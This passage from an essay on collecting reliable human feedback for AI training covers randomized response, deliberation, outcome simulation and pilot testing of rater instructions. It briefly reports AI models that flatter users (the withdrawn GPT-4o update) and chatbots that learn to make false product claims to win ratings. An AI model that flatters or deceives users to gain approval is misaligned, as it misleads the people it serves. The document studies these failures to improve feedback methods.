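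Prelec's proof also requires a large sample. If only three people judge a pair of replies, as is common in preference datasets, one person's answer changes the share of people who chose each reply by 33 percentage points. A developer could use the method on a few items that hundreds of people judge, but it would be impractical for a whole training set.

John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling*, surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about their own research. Incentives for honesty increased admissions of questionable practices, especially those that respondents considered harder to defend. This would be expected if the incentives overcame embarrassment. But the survey was anonymous and nobody knew what the psychologists had done, so more admissions don't prove that the answers were more accurate.

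### Where randomized response worked

Checking these methods properly requires a record of the truth. *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, by Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, used the official county results of a 2011 Mississippi referendum on declaring that life begins at conception. The researchers found voters through public records, asked them by phone how they had voted on the measure, and compared their answers with those results.

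When interviewers asked directly, the estimated "no" vote was more than 20 points too low in most of the 19 counties. According to Pacific Standard's *Flipping Coins to Find the Truth*, 65% of the sample had voted "no", but only 40% said so. Randomized response was among the least biased methods, with as little as a tenth of the direct question's bias. List experiments did better than direct questions but worse than randomized response.

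This is strong evidence that randomized response can work, but the conditions favoured it. The researchers chose counties where many people seemed likely to hide their vote. They gave respondents a practice round, which they thought was important, and used a simple version of the method in which each person either answers truthfully or gives a preset answer, depending on a random outcome. The survey's response rate was only about 5%, although the analysis adjusted for this.

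### Where it did worse than asking directly

Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested several versions online. They gave 6,505 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk a chance to win $2 in one of two dice games by lying about the result, then asked whether they had been honest. In the first game, players privately predicted a roll. One in six should have been right by chance, so the researchers estimated from the number of claimed wins that about a quarter had cheated. When asked directly, only 10% of the cheaters admitted it. Two standard forms of randomized response did not significantly improve on this.

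A newer version, the crosswise model, raised the figure to almost 30%. People get two statements at once and say only whether their answers to them are the same or different. An example in *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model* pairs "I have used cocaine" with "I was born in November or December". Researchers know roughly how many people were born in those months, so they can work out the share of cocaine users in the same way as with Warner's spinner.

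But the crosswise model also counted 10.7% of the honest players as cheaters. In a group of 1,000 people with 250 cheaters, it would count about 75 of the cheaters and about 80 honest players. A researcher who compared only totals would call this a success, because 155 is closer to the true 250 than the 25 or so cheaters who would admit it directly. But more than half of those 155 people had not cheated.

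In the second game, players had to roll a six, and the researchers recorded the rolls. About 5% cheated, and direct questions gave roughly the right figure. The crosswise estimate was about 8 percentage points too high, while one form of randomized response gave a slightly negative estimate, which is impossible if people follow the instructions.

Confusion could explain the high estimates. People who answer at random pull a crosswise estimate towards 50%. If a fifth of respondents did so and the true rate was 5%, the estimate would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14%.

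Fear of looking guilty has the opposite effect. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, report nine experiments. Respondents worried that others would take an innocent answer as an admission. In several experiments, this worry made the estimates lower and less accurate than those from direct questions, and sometimes negative. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable or the researchers described it that way. A simple change to reduce the worry also helped.

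Suppose respondents flip a coin and must say "yes" on heads or answer truthfully on tails, and only 10% have done the embarrassing thing in question. If half get heads and everyone complies, 55% say "yes". If a fifth of the innocent people who get heads refuse to say "yes", the figure falls to 46%, and the estimated share who have done it is −8%. A rater who dislikes crude jokes might similarly refuse to endorse one when two coins come up heads.

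The crosswise model still has defenders. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, argue against the claim that random answers explain its higher estimates. Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth*, asked 1,946 students about a sensitive traffic behaviour and told some of them to make themselves look good. This instruction badly distorted the answers to direct questions but left the crosswise estimates unchanged. The crosswise answers were harder to fake, but that doesn't show that each student understood the question. Höglinger and Jann's study is more informative on this point because the researchers could check for false admissions as well as false denials.

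Paid raters mostly work online, as Höglinger and Jann's participants did, with no interviewer to lead them through a practice round. A developer who wants to use randomized response should therefore test it first on a question with a known answer. For example, raters could use the coins to answer whether they had judged a reply that nobody had seen. The estimated share who had should be close to zero, and an estimate of 10% would suggest that raters were confused. Raters should also use their own coins, because they may suspect that the developer is recording an on-screen spinner.

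### Group totals and single labels

The methods leave a developer with different kinds of data.

| Method | What the developer has for each rater | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized response or the crosswise model | An answer with a known chance of being reversed | Group totals, or training on many labels with a correction |
| List experiment | A count | Group totals only |
| Bayesian truth serum | The rater's stated answer | Labels for single items that many people judge |
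| Flipping during training | The rater's true answer, if the rater was honest | Ordinary labels, with protection only from outsiders |

None of these methods can supply a view that a rater doesn't have. Suppose 1,000 raters find the two jokes equally dull and pick one at random because the form has no button for a tie. After the coin tosses, about half will say "yes", and Warner's formula will estimate that 50% prefer the crude joke. The formula corrects for the coin tosses but not for the raters' random picks. Blair and colleagues' theory also assumes that each person has a true answer to report, though they acknowledge that this may not hold for people without a specific attitude.

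The truth serum has the same limit. A rater with no preference can't use their own opinion to infer other people's, so the payment can only reward a guess. These methods also don't remove the effect of the question's wording. If asking which joke is "more daring" makes most raters favour the crude one, they will still favour it when a coin toss hides their individual answers.

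## Giving raters time, information and discussion

Coin tosses and payments for honesty can reveal an opinion that a rater already holds, but they can't improve a hasty one. To get better judgments, a developer has to change what happens before the rater answers, for example by having raters wait, see what a reply leads to, set out their criteria or talk to other people. Each of these takes more time than a quick click, but relying on quick clicks can cause problems too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model sycophantic, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

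### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this change and others, such as better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company suspects the ratings in particular because user feedback can favour agreeable replies. But it called this an early assessment and did not report how the model behaved when trained without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

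Before the release, a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that specifically measured sycophancy. It relied on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

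The case is good evidence that momentary approval can mislead a developer. It doesn't show that individual users changed their minds, because OpenAI did not report asking users who had pressed thumbs-up to judge the same replies again later.

### Waiting before answering

Kessler, Kivimaki and colleagues (2023), in *Please Take a Minute*, tracked how people's choices changed over 60 seconds. Participants decided whether to give up $1 so that someone else would receive an amount that ranged from $0 to $10. They could enter a choice immediately and change it as often as they liked. The computer then picked one of the 60 seconds at random and paid out the choice on the screen at that moment, or nothing if the screen was blank. This gave people a reason to enter their first impulse quickly and to change it as soon as they preferred something else.

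The table shows the results when the other person had no say.

| Value of X | Gave the dollar at first | Gave the dollar in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.5 | 20.6% | 15.4% |
| 3 to 10 | 56.0% | 60.4% |

With more time, people gave less when giving was wasteful and more when it was efficient. The averages moved only a little because most people kept their first choice. For any value of X, between 16% and 23% of people changed their choice at least once.

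The early choices could have been mistakes. To check, the researchers had another group move money between two accounts of their own, so that only the arithmetic mattered. People in that group who changed their choice settled on a final answer after about 13 seconds, compared with 21 seconds when the money went to someone else. When X was 2 or more, this group's changes also showed no overall direction. People in the main experiment apparently spent the extra seconds deciding how much another person's gain was worth.

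Some of the later choices were clearly better, because giving up the dollar helps nobody when X is 0. But when X is 5, keeping the dollar and giving it away are both defensible, and Kessler and colleagues leave open whether the first or the last choice should count.

Their finding about people with no timer may matter more for AI feedback. These people answered about as fast as others entered their first timed choice, and they gave to a passive recipient about as often. A developer who tells raters to take all the time they need may therefore still collect first impressions.

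Longer delays don't always have an effect. Kessler and colleagues cite one experiment in which waiting a day did not change people's generosity, and another in which waiting a few minutes made people less likely to reject offers in the ultimatum game. The second result suggests that some of the extra rejections by people who believe they are training an AI could also be impulsive.

Economists have tested overnight delays in surveys that ask what people would pay for something not yet on sale. *Giving stated preference respondents “time to think”* (Cook, Jeuland and colleagues, 2011) combined studies of new cholera and typhoid vaccines from India, Bangladesh, Mozambique and Vietnam. People who had a night to think said they would pay about 40% less on average and were more certain of their answers. The lower figure is probably more realistic, because people tend to overstate what they would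 pay when no money changes hands, but nobody could check this because the vaccines weren't for sale.

An older study of sanitation in the Philippines, which Cook and colleagues review, gives a clearer sign of improvement. People who heard a higher opening price said they would pay more, but this effect disappeared after they had a night to think. Their answers no longer depended on an irrelevant detail, which is one of the conditions for a considered judgment.

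Time to think may also make people more consistent. Cook, Whittington and colleagues (2007), in *Reliability of Stated Preferences for Cholera and Typhoid Vaccines with Time to Think*, asked 400 people in the Vietnamese city of Hue to make six choices between vaccines, and gave half of them overnight to decide. The people given overnight made fewer errors such as choosing the more expensive of two otherwise identical vaccines. But errors were rare in both groups, and the interviewers finished one group before starting the other, so something else could have changed in between.

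It isn't clear why waiting overnight helped. In the four-country studies, most people with time to think used it to consult their spouse or family, so the effect may have come from discussion rather than the extra time. Waiting overnight also let people decide without an interviewer present, which would make no difference to a rater who already works alone.

An overnight delay requires two sessions with each rater. *Improving Patient Preference Elicitation by Applying Concepts From the Consumer Research Field*, a review of how researchers ask patients about treatments, estimates that informing people first and asking them a few days later would almost double the time per person. Raters would also have to reread the replies. A developer could use the delay only for a sample of items where it seems most likely to matter, such as personal advice.

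More time doesn't guarantee more attention. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared AI replies that were blurred except around the mouse pointer, so its position showed what each person read. Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread something. Those who disagreed read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Close calls probably cause both slow reading and disagreement, so these figures don't show that reading slowly does harm or that rereading helps.

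Raters also tended to skip the ends of replies, especially replies they rejected. If the false legal deadline is in the last paragraph of the long reply to the tenant, forcing raters to wait a minute won't make them read it. A question about that paragraph might, and de Langis and colleagues suggest asking raters such questions.

### Showing what happens next

Even a careful rater may not know that the deadline is false. They would probably rate the reply lower after learning that the tenant had relied on the deadline and lost the deposit.

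Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they give a rating. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their main test was a shopping task:

1. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three options. Only the chatbot can see the full specifications.
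2. The customer buys one of the options or nothing.
3. A simulator reveals whether the purchase has the feature.
4. The customer rates the chatbot.

Ordinary feedback leaves out the third step, so the rating depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can influence that. Suppose a purchase is worth 1 if it has the feature and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the customer thinks the chance of success is p, the purchase looks worth

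p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

In an invented example, the cheapest television has a 20% chance of having 8K resolution. A chatbot that falsely promises 8K might raise the customer's estimate of that chance to 95%, which makes the purchase look worth 0.9. An honest chatbot says the resolution isn't listed, and the customer buys nothing and gets 0. Immediate ratings therefore favor the lie. Ratings given with hindsight reflect the true 20% chance, which makes the lie worth −0.6 on average.

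The simulator ignores the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by being persuasive. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate. But if the simulator wrongly showed most cheap televisions meeting the customer's needs, the chatbot would learn to recommend them.

The researchers trained one chatbot on immediate feedback and another on feedback given with hindsight. They then had 200 people shop with one or the other. Each person rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether their purchase met the requirement.

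| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, judged by returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have thought the chatbots equally good. The same people gave both ratings and learned only one new fact in between, so the drop from 3.74 to 2.65 is direct evidence that this fact changed their ratings.

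A language model playing the customer gave the feedback used in training. In a separate check, the model preferred the same chatbot as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. This agreement is encouraging, but ten scenarios are very few.

Raters with hindsight can also reward a false answer if they see only the outcome of the choice the customer made. In one failure that the paper reports, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 dishwasher had them, although a $770 one did too. A customer who learns only that the purchase has adjustable racks has no reason to complain. Showing raters what the other options would have led to solves this problem, but gives them more to read.

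Simulating outcomes works well for shopping because one hidden fact determines whether the advice was good. For other kinds of advice, a sound recommendation can turn out badly through bad luck, and a single simulated failure could make it look bad. Raters could instead see several possible outcomes with their probabilities. No simulator could credibly show the effect, a year later, of a blunt reply to the user who asked whether answering the phone could have saved their father. If a developer can wait for feedback, it could ask a random sample of users a week later how the advice worked out.

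A simpler option is to ask raters to imagine the consequences. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited teachers, coaches, counsellors and others whose jobs involve giving advice. They ranked four replies to Reddit posts about self-discipline, first by overall effectiveness and then by benefit to someone who followed the advice for several months. In a study with 49 raters, human comments that an AI had freely edited came first overall but third for long-term benefit, behind two sets of edited AI replies. In a larger study with 161 raters, GPT-4o and GPT-5 did about equally well overall, and GPT-4o's lead on long-term benefit was not statistically significant.

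These results suggest that the long-term question can change a ranking, but the evidence is weak. The question always came second, so some raters may have changed their ranking because they thought a new question required a new answer. Imagining the future also gives raters no new facts, so someone who believes the false deadline will imagine the tenant meeting it.

### Setting out criteria before choosing

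Before ranking any replies, raters in Kumar and colleagues' study scored each one on six statements, such as whether it was clear and tailored to the person, and wrote down one thing they would change. A procedure like this is meant to get raters to check each reply against their criteria before they choose a favourite and start defending it.

Every rater scored the replies before ranking them, so the study can't show whether scoring first worked. In the smaller study, the overall ranking followed a different pattern from the scores, which shows that the criteria don't determine the final choice.

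The raters' suggested changes were an even poorer guide to what people preferred. The researchers had an AI make two edited versions of some human comments, one following suggestions from the larger study and one without them. The versions based on the suggestions came last in both rankings. Length may partly explain this, since those versions averaged 120 words and the freely edited ones 317.

Reasons given after a choice are even more suspect, because people will defend choices they never made. In the mouse-tracking study, 74% of raters who reread anything ended by rereading the reply they went on to choose, as if confirming a decision. Raters gave their reasons only afterwards, by picking from a short list.

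Asking for reasons earlier has its own risk, because people may give more weight to whatever is easiest to put into words. In a 1991 experiment by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students tasted and rated several strawberry jams. Those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam gave ratings that matched expert tasters' rankings less closely than the ratings of students who simply tasted them. Raters may find it just as hard to explain their reaction to the tone of a reply to a grieving user.

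The risk is smaller for questions of fact. Before seeing either reply about the deposit, a rater could answer "What does this tenant need to know?" A rater who writes "whether worn carpet counts as damage, and what to do next" then has two things to look for in both replies. They can use the same list for every reply to that prompt, which limits the extra work. For questions of tone, it is safer to ask for the choice first and the reason afterwards, and to treat the reason as a clue.

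A developer can test this by having a random half of raters list their criteria before rating. If those raters catch more errors than the other half, the lists are worth the time. If the main change is that they favour replies with headings and numbered steps more, listing criteria may be steering them towards qualities that are easy to name.

### Talking it over

Discussion can supply facts that a rater lacks. For example, a rater who knows tenancy law can tell the group that the deadline is false. This helps most when people disagree because someone has made a mistake. When they disagree because their values differ, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) suggests recording the competing views alongside any joint decision.

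Greater agreement after a discussion doesn't show that the judgments have improved. In *DeliChess* (2026), 12 people labelled 34 messages from group discussions of chess puzzles, then revised their labels after seeing a reference answer. Their average agreement with the reference rose from 65% to 92%. According to the paper, the second figure measures how people responded to the reference, not independent agreement. Agreement could rise in the same way among raters who have just heard a confident colleague.

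Raters can also drop distinctions in a group that they make alone. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), people labelled sentences for prejudice against autistic people. Working alone, half marked certain sentences as prejudiced against disabled people but not specifically against autistic people. In a joint session, the group labelled all of those sentences explicitly anti-autistic. Members also felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" in front of others, and chose "unrelated" instead. They may have persuaded one another, or some may have kept quiet about disagreeing.

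Asking people for private answers after a group discussion can help show whether they were persuaded or just kept quiet about disagreeing. Cook and colleagues describe surveys in which people discussed a proposal in a group for about an hour, then stated individually and confidentially what they would pay. They went home for a week, then met and answered again. In one study, more than a third changed their answers during the week. People interviewed alone, with no time to think, named amounts two to four times as high as the group members did. The group members were less certain of their answers than the people interviewed alone, whereas a night to think had made people more certain. Someone who has heard good arguments on both sides may have good reason to be less certain.

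Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, applies the same principle to public policy. A random sample of people fill in a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups with a moderator and question experts who disagree. They then fill in the same questionnaire again, privately. The groups don't have to reach a verdict, so nobody has to agree with the others for the meeting to end. A separate sample who don't take part can show how opinion would have changed without the deliberation.

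Meta and Stanford University used this method in 2023 with more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who discussed how AI chatbots should behave. The same year, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model, then trained a model on the results. Anthropic's participants used a website that didn't let them reply to one another, so there was little discussion.

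Public deliberation suits setting broad rules, such as when a chatbot should refuse to give advice, but it is far too slow for labelling thousands of pairs of replies. Whoever writes the briefing material has considerable influence, so people who disagree with the developer should help to write it.

Simulated discussion is so far a poor substitute for real discussion, though it would be cheaper. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), language models simulated two experts discussing how to label what people had said. The models reproduced only about half of the judgments the real experts had agreed on, even when they started from those experts' own labels.

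For a small set of difficult items, a developer can hold real discussions among raters and take private votes before and after. In a hypothetical example, 100 raters discuss the two deposit replies in groups of five.

| When raters vote | Share choosing the short, correct reply |
|---|---|
| Privately, before the discussion | 55% |
| By a show of hands at the end | 90% |
| Privately, straight afterwards | 75% |
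| Privately, a week later | 72% |

The drop from 90% to 75% shows that some raters went along with the group only in public. The rise from 55% to 75% suggests that the discussion persuaded others, and most of that change lasted. The developer should train on the private votes and keep the early ones as a record of what raters thought before the discussion.

Persuasion can still lead raters to the wrong answer, so some items should contain a known error that most raters miss at first. If the share who are right rises from 30% to 70% after discussion, those who spotted the error have convinced others, but if it falls to 10%, the majority has prevailed through numbers alone. A second group that votes at the same times without discussion would show how much raters change their minds on their own.

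### When a quick answer is the right one

Giving raters more time to think improves their feedback only if the developer wants to know what people think after reflection. A company that wants to predict which reply users will like at first glance should collect first reactions, because its users won't deliberate either. It makes a mistake if it treats those reactions as a measure of whether the advice was good, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

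Study and discussion can also make raters less like the people who will use the model. After an hour studying tenancy law, a rater may no longer notice which sentences would confuse a first-time tenant. Professional experts differ from users in similar ways. OpenAI's testers were experienced model designers who knew its written guidelines well. They noticed a problem that the user tests had missed, but their background could also lead them to object to a style that users have good reason to like.

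A developer can limit this problem by splitting the task, as Coyne recommends, so that experts check the law and users say whether they could follow the advice. If the two groups still disagree about which reply is better overall, the developer can show users the experts' reason, without saying who gave it, and ask them for another private vote. Users who change their minds after reading "the deadline in this reply doesn't exist" were probably missing a fact. If the experts' reason is "this reply is too informal" and users still prefer it, the two groups differ in taste, and the experts' opinion shouldn't count for more than the users'.

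## Testing whether the request changed the answers

The effects of wording, format and audience vary widely between studies, so a developer has to measure them with its own raters and replies, preferably in a pilot before spending most of its budget.

### A pilot with five checks

One pilot can include all of these checks:

1. Assign each rater to one version of the request at random. A developer that instead gives the new version to next month's raters can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the month.
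2. Show each rater some pairs of replies twice, with the same wording and enough other items in between that the rater has probably forgotten the first answer.
3. Ask about some pairs twice in equivalent words.
4. Swap the order of the two replies for a random half of the raters.
5. Interview a few raters about what they thought the question meant and what they looked for in the replies.

Ghafouri and colleagues, who have applied survey research on non-attitudes to model training, suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. For a project with 10,000 answers at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250. They also recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which only works if each rater does hundreds of items. Even with 20 repeats, the estimate of a rater's consistency is rough, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points if the rater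 truly agrees with their own earlier answers 80% of the time. When raters do fewer items, the developer can measure the consistency of the whole group but not of each rater.

It is hard to reword a request without changing its meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent, but reject a pair in which one version asks about accuracy and the other about accuracy and completeness. They also treat "harmful" and "dangerous" as equivalent, which is doubtful, since a cruel joke can be harmful without being dangerous. Interviews before the pilot can reveal such differences.

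Swapping the order of the two replies lets the developer measure and remove any advantage a reply gets from its position. Suppose raters choose reply A 62% of the time when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right. The average, 56%, is a better estimate of A's support than the 62% the developer would have recorded if A had always appeared on the left.

A developer can also test several changes to a request in one experiment. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They varied whether the first three suggestions were right, whether people who flagged an error also had to correct it, and whether accurate work earned a bonus. Combining these gave eight versions, so they could test each change by comparing about half of the participants with the other half. They also registered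 their hypotheses in advance, which matters because a developer who tries 20 changes that have no effect can expect one to look significant by chance.

The results also show why random assignment matters. People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did, and sceptics caught more errors. If one version had happened to attract more sceptics, it would have looked like the better design.

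### A split-ballot example

Suppose a developer has 20 pairs of replies like the ones about the tenant's deposit. In each pair, reply A is short and correct, and reply B is longer and more sympathetic. One group of raters is asked "Which reply is more helpful?" and a second group is asked "Which reply helps the user more?" Each group gives 400 answers. The first group prefers A in 56% of its answers, and the second group prefers A in 48%.

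To check whether chance could explain the gap, the developer divides it by its standard error:

z = (0.56 − 0.48)/√(0.52 × 0.48 × (1/400 + 1/400)) = 0.08/0.035 ≈ 2.3

The 0.52 is the share preferring A across both versions. If the versions had the same effect, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, so a z of 2.3 looks like evidence of a wording effect.

The effect would matter for training. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 56% implies that A's score is ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24, higher than B's, while 48% implies a gap of ln(0.48/0.52), or −0.08. Training on ratings from one version would push the model toward short replies, and training on ratings from the other would push it toward long ones. Pooling the data gives a gap of 0.08, which doesn't match either group's.

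However, the calculation assumes 800 independent answers. If each rater judged all 20 pairs, each version had only 20 raters, and someone who likes short replies probably prefers A in many pairs. Survey researchers correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per rater and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same rater. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The 400 answers per version therefore carry about as much information as 138 independent answers, and z falls to 2.3/√2.9, or about 1.3. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 20 points, so the pilot results are consistent with no wording effect or a large one.

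The developer can estimate ρ from the pilot. Beck and colleagues estimated a design effect of only 1.25 from earlier data on a similar task, but judging tone probably depends more on personal taste than reading figures from a table does.

The developer would need fewer answers in total if more raters each gave fewer answers. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 points requires about 610 independent answers per version. If answers from the same rater have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, each version needs either 88 raters giving 20 answers each or 170 raters giving 5 each. The second plan requires about half as many answers, but the developer has to recruit and train more people.

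Another option is to give every rater both wordings, each for a random half of the items. A rater's preference for short replies then affects both wordings equally. This wouldn't work for a statement about who will see the answers or what they are for, because raters can't forget it halfway through.

### Exact repeats as a baseline

People sometimes change their answers even when the request stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and their answers agreed 68% of the time. They picked the same reply again in 34 of the 46 cases where they had called it "much better" (74%) and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (59%). With so few cases, this difference could be due to chance. A move from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent, so people reversed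 their preferences less often than they gave inconsistent answers.

The researchers then tested their reward model only on pairs with a clear preference. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the close calls, where a different request could most easily change the rater's answer.

Other judgments are steadier. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two replies were, then showed some pairs again much later in reversed order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Random ratings would be that close only 52% of the time.

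A developer needs exact repeats to interpret the reworded items. If 30% of answers change when the wording changes, but 20% change when it stays the same, the rewording accounts for only about 10 percentage points. Without the exact repeats, the developer might attribute all 30 to the rewording.

### Four types of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two public datasets. In one, PRISM, people talked with chatbots and scored the replies from 1 to 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person scored the same model's identical replies to identical prompts at least 15 points apart. They sorted these cases into four types.

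| Type of answer | What produced it | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no view | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view from whatever stood out | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the reply or misused the scale | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
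| Genuine preference | The rater had a real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The paper recommends dropping non-attitudes or giving them little weight, redesigning the request where people construct preferences, fixing the task or screening raters where there are artifacts, and training on genuine preferences.

The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the 44 inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are overall, because they classified only the inconsistent answers.

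The classification also rests on judgments about the content, and nobody asked the raters why their scores had changed. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks were classified as non-attitudes. Most of this pattern follows from the definition, because one criterion for a non-attitude was that nobody could plausibly have a preference about the content. The paper nevertheless presents the pattern as evidence that the categories are meaningful.

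### Scores given beside other replies

The greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100 is the paper's most striking example, but PRISM's raters scored each reply alongside others. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 1,500 participants saw up to four replies from different models in the first turn of a conversation, then two from their preferred model in each later turn. They scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the numerical score.

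A rater with steady preferences could still give the same reply very different scores if they used the slider to separate the replies on the screen. For example, "Hi there! How can I help you today?" might deserve a high score beside three clumsy greetings and a low one beside three warmer ones. Ghafouri and colleagues matched the prompt, reply and model, but don't report matching the other replies on the screen. Scores can be converted into rankings, so they could check whether the greeting kept the same rank each time.

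Some of the repeats may have come from a single occasion. One prompt remarked that someone was "confused and befuddled", which few people would type in two conversations. Because later turns showed two replies from the same model, the rater may have seen two identical replies side by side and given them different scores to pick a winner. The difference in scores would then come from a fault in the format rather than a change of mind over time.

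Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that each rater's scores contain some noise. Part of a 15-point difference may come from moving the slider imprecisely, but this can't explain a range from 10 to 100.

The measured rate of inconsistency depends on which items count as similar. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar texts were, with 1 as a perfect match. At a threshold of 0.9, they report that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical replies, so many raters may have had a good reason to give different scores.

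In a robustness check, the paper reports a rate of 55% at the same threshold, apparently from a much wider pool of about 44,000 pairs. The rate stayed between 54% and 55% as the threshold rose from 0.6 to 1. If the measure picked out items that deserved the same score, the rate should have fallen as the items became more alike. Neither 20% nor 55% is a reliable estimate of how often raters contradict themselves.

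### Equivalent requests with different harm scores

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked at seven pairs of similar prompts, using a lower similarity threshold of 0.7. They judged three pairs equivalent. In the other four, they judged one prompt clearly more harmful, for instance because it concerned younger children.

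| Pairs judged equivalent | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|
| Two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% |
| Two questions about finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% |
| Two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% |
| All three | 16.7% |

One person scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. For the four unequal pairs, 7.9% of answers scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher than the more harmful one. The researchers interpreted these reversals as non-attitudes and large gaps on equivalent pairs as constructed preferences.

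The pairs treated as equivalent may not be equivalent. One of the app prompts includes a statement that the researcher won't exploit the weaknesses, while the other includes a request for "detailed steps". In the paper, a statement of safe intent counts as a reason to rate a different prompt less harmful. Li and colleagues also used a language model to write 11 variants of each original prompt, ranging from benign to unambiguously harmful, and up to two variants of the same original could enter the final set. Some similar prompts may therefore have been written to differ in harm.

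Also, nobody rated an identical prompt twice, so some of the 16.7% could be ordinary inconsistency. The result still gives developers a good reason to test rewordings, but it doesn't show how much of the variation came from the wording.

The researchers also surveyed 15 people using two reworded pairs. One pair showed a statistically significant shift, and two participants changed a score by at least 15 points.

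### Filtering out inconsistent raters

The paper's best-known result is that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Its measure of inconsistency for this test doesn't compare repeated answers. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random groups of prompts:

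inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme/expected variance in a random group of the same size

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm. Suppose three privacy prompts are mildly, moderately and severely harmful. A rater who scores them 20, 50 and 80 has a higher variance within the theme than one who scores them all 90. A high ratio could therefore mean that a rater is distinguishing more carefully between levels of harm.

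Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the other raters. Dropping the half with higher ratios would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, but the paper describes the full 13.2 points as the shift that filtering causes.

The flips come from a simulation in which five raters vote on each of 150 prompts and a score of 50 marks the boundary of harm. Compared with using all raters, using only those with low ratios changed the majority for 17 prompts (11.3%), and using only those with high ratios changed it for 11 (7.3%). The headline figure of 18.6% appears to be their sum, so filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority for 11.3% of prompts.

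Even that figure needs to be compared with the number of verdicts that would flip after removing a random half of the raters, which the paper doesn't report. Some would flip, because Li and colleagues deliberately filled their dataset with borderline prompts, for which a few votes can easily change the majority.

Filtering can also change whose opinions count. Here it would favour raters who find more prompts harmful. Before removing any raters, a developer should compare their average scores with those of the raters it would keep. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains unknown whether filtering improves the trained reward model.

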